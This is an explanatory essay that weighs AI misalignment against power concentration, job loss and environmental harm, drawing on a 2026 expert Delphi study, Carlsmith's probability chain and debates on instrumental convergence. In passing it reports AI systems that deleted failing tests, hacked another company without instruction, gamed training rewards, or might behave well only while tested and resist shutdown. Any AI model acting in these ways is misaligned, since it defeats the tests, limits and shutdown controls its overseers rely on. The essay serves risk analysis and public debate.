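# Ranking the Catastrophic Risks of AI: Misalignment, Concentrated Power, Job Loss and Environmental Damage

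## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause several kinds of large-scale harm, and people who accept this still disagree about which harm matters most. Some fear that AI systems will escape human control and kill everyone. Others worry that a government or company will use obedient AI to gain power nobody can take back. Still others worry about lost jobs, or about the electricity and water that data centres consume. The disagreement matters in practice because money and attention are scarce. A foundation has a limited budget, a ministry may have only a handful of officials who understand the technology, and a researcher who works on one problem for five years has less time for the others. Each has to decide which harm to put first, or else work on whichever one is in the news.

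### The terms

People use a few of the central words loosely, and some of the quarrel comes from that.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In a mild case, a company asks a coding program to fix its failing software tests, and the program deletes them. In a more serious case in July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, on its own, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (p(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe) finds little evidence that the agents in that incident acted of their own volition. That may be right, but a system that works towards something nobody asked for is misaligned whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does.

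Extinction is the death of all humans. An AI system might cause it by designing a virus, paying a laboratory to make it, and then releasing it. Existential risk is a wider term that covers the risk of extinction and the risk of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Public debate often omits the second part. A world government that watched every citizen, crushed all opposition and never fell would be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people living under it, because humanity would never regain the freedom to build anything better.

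In an AI takeover, AI systems take control of the future from humans, whether or not humans survive. For example, the systems that run the armies, banks and power grids might stop accepting orders while people live on as their dependants. In power concentration, a small group of people gains extreme and possibly lasting control through AI that obeys them. If a president's soldiers, police and tax officials are all machines that do exactly what the president intends, the president needs nobody's consent to ignore an election. Lock-in is an outcome that lasts for a very long time and is close to irreversible, such as a constitution that machines enforce and that no later generation can amend.

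A few invented cases show where the boundary of "existential" runs.

| Case | Do humans survive? | Who ends up in control? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed virus kills everyone | No | No human | Yes |
| AI systems rule for good and keep humans as dependants | Yes | AI systems | Yes |
| A dictator with obedient AI founds a regime that never ends | Yes | A small group | Yes |
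| A dictator with obedient AI falls after ten years and democracy returns | Yes | A small group, for a time | No |
| AI puts half of all workers out of a job, and the economy recovers in a generation | Yes | Humans, much as before | No |

The last two cases would still be terrible. They fall outside the definition because people can recover from them.

Misalignment also differs in kind from the other entries in such a comparison because it is a cause, with extinction as one possible result. Anyone who ranks it against job loss, which is a result, has to state which result of misalignment they mean.

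### From the 2023 statement to the autumn of 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its many signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The environmental writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock also signed, although the statement does not mention climate change. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

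The sentence compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with AI's other harms. In the press release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment were immediate risks that also needed attention. Critics still read the sentence as a ranking of AI's harms, and the word "priority" encouraged that reading.

In the most careful reply, published the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. Their paper, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, society should first deal with the harms that AI was already doing or was sure to worsen, such as inequality and the loss of freedom to powerful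 governments and companies. If instead the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them ought to shut their data centres at once. Lazar and colleagues also thought that a "rogue human" with AI's help would do damage long before a rogue AI could, and that the rules the industry was asking for would entrench the industry.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also argues for work on harms that researchers can already study, such as governments' use of facial recognition to track people, because forecasts become more uncertain the further ahead they look. An October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security describes the whole debate as partly a contest over power and resources.

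Part of the argument by Lazar and colleagues is weaker now. It relied on the signatories believing that the danger was distant, but by the summer of 2026 many people inside the companies did not believe that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed hacks by their own AI systems. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI research.

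On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

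Hubinger's estimate was reported more widely than its qualifications. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, he gave it as his personal view, not Anthropic's, and called the risk from today's models low. The BBC pointed out, in a report that Vesti.bg relayed in Bulgarian as *„Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%“*, that he did not explain in any detail how the killing would happen. His estimate covers only extinction, so it excludes any takeover or dictatorship that humans survive. Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable" on British television that evening. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for companies and governments to pace frontier AI development together.

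Replies continued into November, and many questioned the motives of the people giving the warning. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said in the same BBC report that she suspected some of it was publicity, as both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, accused the industry of imposing the extinction story on everyone else, and thought it better to criticize the story's framing than its probabilities. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, dismissed the prospect of extinction entirely and accused everyone who tells the story of selling something.

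The motives of people who warn about AI are weak evidence for or against the danger. An article in Breakthrough Journal observes that some people take the developers' alarm as proof that the danger is real, while others take it as proof of a commercial scheme. The commercial explanation fits a company about to list its shares better than it fits Coxon, who had just resigned, or Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. But sincere people can also misjudge probabilities, so Hubinger's sincerity doesn't support the figure of 10%.

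Many members of the public seem to take both the threat to human survival and job loss seriously. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports a survey by Blue Rose Research, dated 9 September, with roughly 2,300 responses. 64% said that advanced AI was at least somewhat likely to endanger the survival of humanity one day, and 80% thought that many jobs would disappear in the next five to ten years. Blue Rose is close to the Democratic Party, and a technology think tank has criticised its AI polling for leading questions, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. Still, if the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of them held both beliefs.

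### Who puts which harm first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, ranks misalignment first. Its researcher Aaron Scher argued in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that if humanity builds superintelligent AI with current methods, it will go catastrophically wrong. Coxon takes a similar view, writing that no other human activity poses this level of danger. The view is common among AI safety specialists but not universal. McLean interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but he met more opposition to such standard views than he had expected.

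Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get all their information through AI. This is less dramatic than a coup with robot soldiers, though control over what everyone reads could well be a step towards one. Franzen holds a similar view. He is less afraid of AI killing humanity than of people using AI to oppress and kill others, which includes ordinary crime and war as well as the seizure of power.

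Lazar and colleagues put present and near-term social harms first. So does Branko Marcetic, who wrote in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe to see the havoc AI is causing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wants more thought given to jobs and schools. He complained in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that existential risk draws attention away from such subjects.

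Environmental damage is harder to place because none of these writers ranks it first. Lazar and colleagues mention climate change, but as a global priority that competes with AI, not as something AI makes worse. For now, environmental damage seems to be one of several risks that other camps list, rather than the main concern of its own camp.

Another position is not to rank the harms at all, because the same remedies work against several of them. Hendrycks came close to this in 2023, when he asked governments to address the immediate risks and extinction together. Bengio proposed a more concrete remedy of this kind in 2026. In a WIRED expert panel, which Mediafax summarised in *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, he described the race between the United States and China, and the one between companies, as a fight for domination. He wants developers to slow down work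 on the most advanced systems so that society can prepare its protections. A slowdown, if it held, would give researchers more time to solve misalignment, legislators more time to restrain anyone who hopes to dominate, and workers more time to adjust, so people can support it without ranking the harms.

On the same panel, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned about AI in the operation of nuclear systems, the biologist Steph Guerra about AI that helps people develop pathogens, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor about cyberattacks, and Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project about lost jobs. Work on one of these dangers does little to reduce the others. Retraining office workers, for example, will not make a nuclear plant safer, so a funder who can pay for only one of the two still has to rank them.

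### Largest, likeliest, first in line

People in this dispute often answer different questions. They may be asking which harm would be largest if it happened, which is most likely to happen, or which deserves the next grant, official or year of research, and the answers can differ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people and a 90% chance of putting fifty million out of work. Extinction is then the larger harm and job loss the more likely one, but these facts don't settle where the next million dollars should go. If a retraining scheme has a good record and nobody can name a useful alignment project that lacks money, the million should probably go to retraining. It should probably go to alignment if governments already spend billions on retraining while promising alignment teams cannot pay their staff, even though the harms are the same.

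Many of the statements from 2023 and 2026 look different when sorted this way. Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of the likelihood of a single outcome. Scher is talking mainly about the size of the danger, and about what follows if humanity builds a certain kind of machine. LeCun's "biggest danger" could mean the largest or the most likely, and the difference matters because a person could think that centralised control is much more likely than extinction but also much less bad. Lazar and colleagues separated importance, likelihood and urgency more carefully than most, and their remark that society can reduce present harms now, without waiting for a scientific advance, is about where effort can help. By contrast, the signatories of the 2023 statement called for the danger to be made a priority and gave only its size as a reason.

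Some of the loudest disagreements may therefore be about priorities rather than facts. Mollick told Mills that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he objected to the share of attention it gets. A ministry could fully accept both Hubinger's estimate and Mollick's forecast for jobs, and it would still have to find out what another year of its work could change about either.

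## Choosing what the ranking measures

Anyone ranking the dangers of AI must first decide what to count, such as deaths or lost income, and how far ahead to look, such as five years or a century. These choices can determine the order before anyone debates how likely each danger is.

Expected loss is the usual way to combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. It is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss if it happens. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 100 lives, even though the actual toll would be either zero or 1,000. Expected loss makes it possible to compare small chances of huge losses with large chances of small ones.

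Four invented harms show how much depends on the choices around that sum.

| Harm (all figures invented) | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 30 years | Deaths if it happens | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job slump | 40% | 60% | 50,000 | Yes |
| AI-designed pandemic | 5% | 20% | 20 million | Yes |
| AI takeover that kills everyone | 0.01% | 3% | 8.2 billion | No |
| Permanent dictatorship | 0.5% | 5% | 10,000 | No |

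The same beliefs can put the job slump, the pandemic or the takeover first, depending on what the ranking measures. The job slump is the most likely. The pandemic has the most expected deaths over five years, with 1 million to the takeover's 820,000. Over thirty years, the takeover leads with 246 million expected deaths, compared with only 4 million for the pandemic.

The dictatorship comes last by expected deaths over both periods, because a death count misses most of what is bad about it. Someone who cares most about whether people could ever recover would rank it above the pandemic. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, base their main distinction on recovery. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population (about 820 million people today) but humanity can eventually recover, and existential if humanity can't. Mass unemployment that destabilises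 whole economies is catastrophic by their definition.

A grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates how badly a harm affects each victim from how many people it reaches, from a single person up to nearly all future generations. The grid is useful for sorting harms, but it doesn't provide a way to weigh severity against scope. One person's death is "crushing" but personal in scope, while a slight loss to every later generation is barely noticeable but enormous in scope. Which is worse depends partly on how much unborn people count, a moral question that measuring severity can't settle.

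### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

In June 2026 Saeri, Graham and colleagues, a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an unusually broad comparison of AI's harms. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The last round closed months before the hacks by AI systems that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, so the ratings do not reflect them.

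The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. For each risk in a field they knew, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points showed how likely they thought each level was "to occur from [Risk Name] over the next 5 years", as MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, reproduces the question. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" estimated a 15% chance that the risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030.

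The panellists gave their ratings under two scenarios. In the first, business as usual, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers kept that description short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget or law, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist who rated misalignment attributed much of the improvement in the second scenario to slower AI progress and to rules that force laboratories to adopt basic security. Another objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear safety does not cut corners to save money.

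The results below are averages across the experts in each field. The study reports that mitigations lower the figure for misalignment by 8 points, to 9%, which implies about 17% without them.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
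| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% | 71 |
| Environmental harm | over 10% | 12% | 34 |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% | 66 |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. With mitigations, only five did. Those five included environmental harm, which was level with weapons and cyberattacks, but not misalignment. The list therefore changes noticeably depending on whether the reader expects governments to act.

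The differences between neighbouring rows are too small to rely on heavily. For example, the 95% intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) mostly overlap. The figure for environmental harm comes from only 34 people, the smallest group for any risk.

### Where misalignment comes in the lists

The study ranks the risks in more than one way. Its headline list of the five most severe risks uses mean severity, which is the average after the severity levels are converted to numbers from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Dangerous capabilities, competition, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, power centralization 3.47 and false information 3.44, while misalignment did not make the list.

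Misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, about 17% compared with 12.8%, but it ranks lower when harm is measured by the average case. False information may well do a great deal of moderate harm and only occasionally cause a disaster, while misalignment seems to have both a larger chance of disaster and a larger chance that little happens. Just as a person insuring a house cares little about the average year, someone worried about the survival of humanity has reason to look at the worst level of harm first.

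Mean severity also treats the step from severe to catastrophic as the same size as the step from negligible to minor, although the losses at the top of the scale are many thousands of times greater. Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm, and another has a 60% chance of catastrophic harm and a 40% chance of minor harm. The first scores 4.0 and the second 3.8, so the second ranks as less severe even though it will probably kill more than a million people. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive chart of the results, sorts by the catastrophic share unless the reader switches to the mean.

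For the study's remaining list, all the experts, whatever their field, chose up to three risks that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Misalignment is outside this top five too. The list does not show a consensus. If the experts had spread three choices each evenly over the 24 risks, every risk would have received 12.5%, and the top risk received only about twice that. The list also differs a lot from the severity ratings in places. For example, overreliance on AI was eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity.

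The study's risk categories overlap, so its results are weak evidence that experts regard misalignment as a lesser danger. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or copy themselves, and its definition includes harm from such systems when they are misaligned. An AI system that pursued its own goals by hacking a power grid could therefore count as either "dangerous capabilities" or misalignment. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the top category as including misalignment, so a reader of the news could reasonably believe that misalignment came first, while a reader of the study's tables could reasonably believe that it missed the top five.

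Merging the categories would probably move misalignment up the ranking, but adding 17% to 21.5% would be a mistake because it could count the same disaster twice. It would also be a mistake to treat 18 risks at 10% each as a near-certain catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the researchers warn against this reading because they never asked for that combined probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

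The heading for power, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", covers much more than a small group gaining extreme and lasting control. One panellist defended a high rating by noting that the ten largest companies make up 38% of the S&P 500 share index. Another worried about large firms driving promising start-ups into distressed sales. These are real concerns about markets, but they are very different from a dictatorship with robot soldiers, and the 18% covers both.

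### A market loss and extinction in the same class

The study's definition of "catastrophic" is its weakest part for comparing misalignment with other harms. The experts used a table that described each level of severity in ten areas of harm, including deaths, money, the environment, privacy and democracy. For deaths, the top level was "more than 1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity". For money, it covered losses from 100 billion dollars to more than 10 trillion. A costly year for the stock market, a pandemic that kills two million people and human extinction would therefore all count as catastrophic.

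A 10% chance of one million deaths is an expected loss of 100,000 lives. A 0.1% chance of losing all 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 8.2 million lives, 82 times as many, so the second risk ranks higher by expected deaths. Ranking by the study's catastrophe column would put the first risk higher, at 10% against 0.1%.

The same thing could happen with the real figures. If every catastrophe covered by the highest one, 21.5%, killed exactly one million people, the expected loss would be 215,000 deaths. If one in a thousand of the misalignment catastrophes killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be only 0.017%, but those cases alone would account for about 1.4 million expected deaths. The one in a thousand is an invented figure, and the study has no real one because the experts estimated the top level as a whole, without separating out extinction.

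But expected loss depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate. If the chance of extinction in the first calculation were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss would be 82,000 lives, and the one-million-death risk would rank first again. People are bad at telling such tiny probabilities apart, and a survey of this kind would not help them much. It is still better to argue about the probability than about the wording of a severity scale, because the disagreement is at least explicit.

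The scale also values lives inconsistently when it equates deaths with financial losses. At one level, it equates one million deaths with losses of 100 billion dollars, which, taken literally, values a life at 100,000 dollars. Two levels down, at "substantial", it pairs 1 to 99 deaths with losses of 1 million to 100 million dollars, or about a million dollars a life. The difference comes from using one scale for every kind of harm, and nobody on the research team believes that a death matters ten times less in a big disaster. Saeri and colleagues say that the levels may not match across areas, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

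Some of the experts noticed the effect on their own answers. One calculated that if a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future where society was flourishing overall. Another rated cybercrime on the basis that it already costs more than 20 billion dollars a year, which this expert took as the catastrophic threshold, apparently by spreading the 100 billion over five years. The researchers had raised the threshold from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars after a pilot, because some risks already did more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of 50 billion dollars is too large to count as severe and too small to count as catastrophic.

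The 11% for inequality and unemployment could largely reflect lost wages, a serious harm but one a country can recover from. It is not an 11% chance of anything like a million deaths. The 12% for environmental harm could cover anything from expensive damage to the "global ecological collapse" at the far end of the table.

It is also unclear how much of a harm AI must add for that harm to count. In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a post by one of the researchers announcing the results, Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If not, AI might be associated with dangers that it has not made worse. A panellist illustrated the same problem with a medical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so keeps them off transplant lists. Whether the formula does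 harm overall depends on what those patients would have had without it. The problem is hard to avoid for environmental damage, because climate change was already severe before AI data centres existed.

### The people behind the numbers

The ranking depends on whose judgement goes into it as well as on the scale. The panellists were specialists in AI risk and did not have the track record in prediction that professional forecasters have. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best generalist forecasters do. Some panellists also volunteered, and more worried specialists may have been more likely to do so.

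People rated only the fields they knew, so differences between the ratings partly reflect differences between the groups of experts. If experts on misalignment are more pessimistic by temperament than experts on environmental harm, that alone would move misalignment up the list. The list of top concerns avoids this problem because everyone could choose from all 24 risks, but most people were then judging subjects outside their expertise, so neither list is clearly better.

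The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. An average of 17% could mean that everyone estimated 17%, or that half estimated 1% and the other half 33%. The researchers found that the experts disagreed most over the chance of the worst outcomes, and more about risks with no track record, including misalignment and power centralization. On misalignment, one panellist expected that by 2030 AI systems could mount long and sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit, to cause many smaller harms, and some doubted that AI has goals at all.

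Forecasting tournaments, in which people make and defend numerical predictions, have produced far lower figures for AI catastrophe than the Delphi study, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, according to Saeri and colleagues. One reason is that a tournament they use for comparison counted only events with at least 800 million deaths as catastrophes, while the Delphi study's threshold was one million. The participants also differed, and these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to each difference. Saeri and colleagues also note that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. The platform question they cite has a much lower threshold for deaths, one thousand, but a higher one for financial losses, $200 billion.

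The study is still good evidence that a large group of specialists takes several kinds of AI harm seriously and disagrees about which should rank first. But it is poor evidence on whether misalignment deserves first place, because the main reason people give for putting it there is extinction, which the study didn't measure separately.

Single estimates need the same care. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is far more alarming than the panel's 17% for misalignment, because his is for the death of all humans within a decade, while the panel's covers any harm at least as severe as a loss of 100 billion dollars over five years.

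### What a ranking has to state

Anyone who publishes a ranking of AI's harms should state the choices below, so that readers can alter one and see whether the order changes. The middle column gives the Delphi study's choices.

| Choice | In the Delphi study | An alternative that could change the order |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as loss | Ten areas on one scale, including deaths and money | Deaths alone, or separate scales |
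| Where the top level begins | 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars | 800 million deaths, or extinction only |
| Time span | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Thirty years, or a century |
| What people do about the risk | Business as usual, or pragmatic mitigations | A treaty that slows AI development |
| Reversibility | No separate level for permanent harm | A separate class for losses without recovery |
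| Who counts | Human beings and their institutions | Animals, AI systems, or future generations |
| Average or worst case | Both, in different lists | Expected deaths |
| Compared with what | Left open | Only the harm that AI adds |
| How the risks are divided | 24 headings that overlap | All misalignment under one heading |

The study included the welfare of AI systems among its 24 risks, but its scale did not cover harm to them. The researchers left the results for this risk out of their main charts and asked readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgment on it.

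The ranking also depends on which humans it counts. The panel judged the companies that supply computing power and data to be barely vulnerable to most of the 24 risks. The few exceptions included environmental harm, cyberattacks and weapons, security flaws, and dangerous capabilities. A data-centre operator ranking the risks to its own business could therefore reasonably put environmental harm near the top, while a health ministry using the same survey to protect patients might start with privacy or discrimination.

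The claim that misalignment is the biggest AI risk is too vague to check. A more specific version is that misaligned AI has the highest expected death toll among people alive today, over the next thirty years, if governments add no new rules. A critic could then dispute the probability, for example, or ask why the claim leaves out people not yet born.

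## Estimating the risk from misaligned AI

There has never been an AI takeover, so people can't estimate its probability from past cases. They either divide the risk into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask many experts for an overall figure. The estimates range from well under 1% to near certainty.

### Six links in a chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the risk that by 2070 AI systems will seek power that nobody meant them to have and humans will lose control for good. He took the step-by-step approach, splitting the argument into six claims and giving each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

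| Link | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Overall result if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Developers can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
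| Power-seeking | Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. The last column shows the product if one probability were 100% and the others stayed the same.

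Halving the probability of any link halves the result, but raising the two links at 40%, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, could increase it the most. Setting both at 80% gives 21%, while setting both at 10% gives 0.3%. Two readers could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than sixty even if they agreed about how fast AI is improving and how much companies want to build it.

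Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at only 40% partly because he expected ordinary tests to catch many dangerous systems before release, and because companies would fear lawsuits and regulators. He did not go lower, because a system might behave well in tests in order to reach the public, or might be so profitable that a company released it despite the risk. He was also unsure that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a complete loss of control, because a disaster on that scale, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, could well lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements.

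In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate links. Faster AI progress alone would barely explain the increase. If feasibility and incentives were both certain, his other four figures would give 9.9%, so he may also have become more worried about what happens after companies build the systems. His 65% for feasibility now looks low. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that many people expect AI to match the most competent humans at most mental work within a decade. They also warn that a race between the United States and China would encourage both countries to neglect safety, which could raise the probabilities for the alignment and power-seeking links.

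Multiplying the probabilities of several claims can produce too low an estimate. To estimate the probability of disempowerment, a reader has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and people who don't fully imagine it will probably choose too low a number. Adding more claims also tends to lower the product, because people rarely give any claim a probability of 99%. Carlsmith reran the argument with three claims instead of six and still got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to his earlier answers by then. The product also leaves out disasters that can happen even if one of the claims is false, such as one caused by a dangerous system that someone builds out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for these.

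When he tried his lowest and highest plausible figures for every link, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also pointed out that the people he talked to most about the subject were mostly already worried about it. The 5% is therefore much more useful for finding out where two people disagree than as a measurement.

### The case for near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think the danger is far greater. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. They consider it close to certain that such a system would be difficult to align, seek power, disempower humanity and cause a catastrophe. They leave open whether anyone will build one, since governments could forbid it.

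To argue that alignment is difficult, Yudkowsky and Soares first point to how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Nobody can reliably read from those numbers what the model will pursue in circumstances that never came up in training. Similarly, evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and humans now make sweeteners that supply almost none. On disempowerment, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to an amateur playing chess against a far stronger program, who can't predict the program's moves but can be confident of losing.

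Setting their four links to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's own figures for feasibility and incentives gives an overall probability of 52%. The comparison is rough because they mean a system far more capable than all humans, while his first link covers much weaker ones, such as an AI that beats every human at scientific research but could still lose to an army.

The chess comparison also favors the AI, because a chess program doesn't need laboratories, materials or time for experiments. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explained why a design for a deadly virus is a long way from a working one. The steps have to happen in the right order and at the right temperature, and one mistake can ruin the whole thing. Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who warned about AI in nuclear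 systems, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. That is a fair objection to the prediction as a whole, since nobody can test it safely in advance, but it applies less to the separate links, because researchers can already test whether models deceive their users or resist shutdown.

Near certainty about disempowerment is the easiest to defend, provided the system really is far more capable than all of humanity. It is hard to be nearly certain about alignment, because that requires great confidence about how future research will turn out.

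### Would a capable AI seek power?

The links for alignment difficulty and power-seeking both depend on an idea called instrumental convergence. Some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. An AI trying to cure malaria and an AI trying to win at chess can both do better with more computers, and neither can finish if someone turns it off.

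Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to show that AI would cause a catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, very few of the people who want a pay rise want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe also needs what he calls "catastrophic goal pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

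Supporters of the argument point to AI systems that learned the wrong goal in training. One system was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad replies that many of these systems were very simple, and that modern language models understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

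The refusal is weak evidence. It shows that the model knew the right answer, but a system can know the right answer and still act differently when it has a task to finish. As Thorstad himself notes, a system that wanted to disempower humans would be unlikely to tell them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's chain and adds the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how such a system will behave afterwards.

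There is also a mathematical argument for instrumental convergence, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They measure the power of a position by how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They prove that, for most goals, plans that keep more options open tend to be best. "Most" here means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the possible outcomes. Suppose an agent must end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on.

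Thorstad objects that we can learn little about an AI's actual goals by counting the possible ones. He could help an old woman cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of reassigning his values among those choices would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he was nearly a criminal. He also imagines a "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If 96 Dreamland states were added to the four choices above, one of them would have the highest reward in 96% of the reassignments. So either designers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or counting goals is a poor way to predict behaviour.

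The second conclusion is much more plausible, so this objection to the theorem succeeds. Even a proof that AI systems resist being switched off would mainly show that a power-hungry AI is hard to stop. The argument also requires evidence that AI will be power-hungry.

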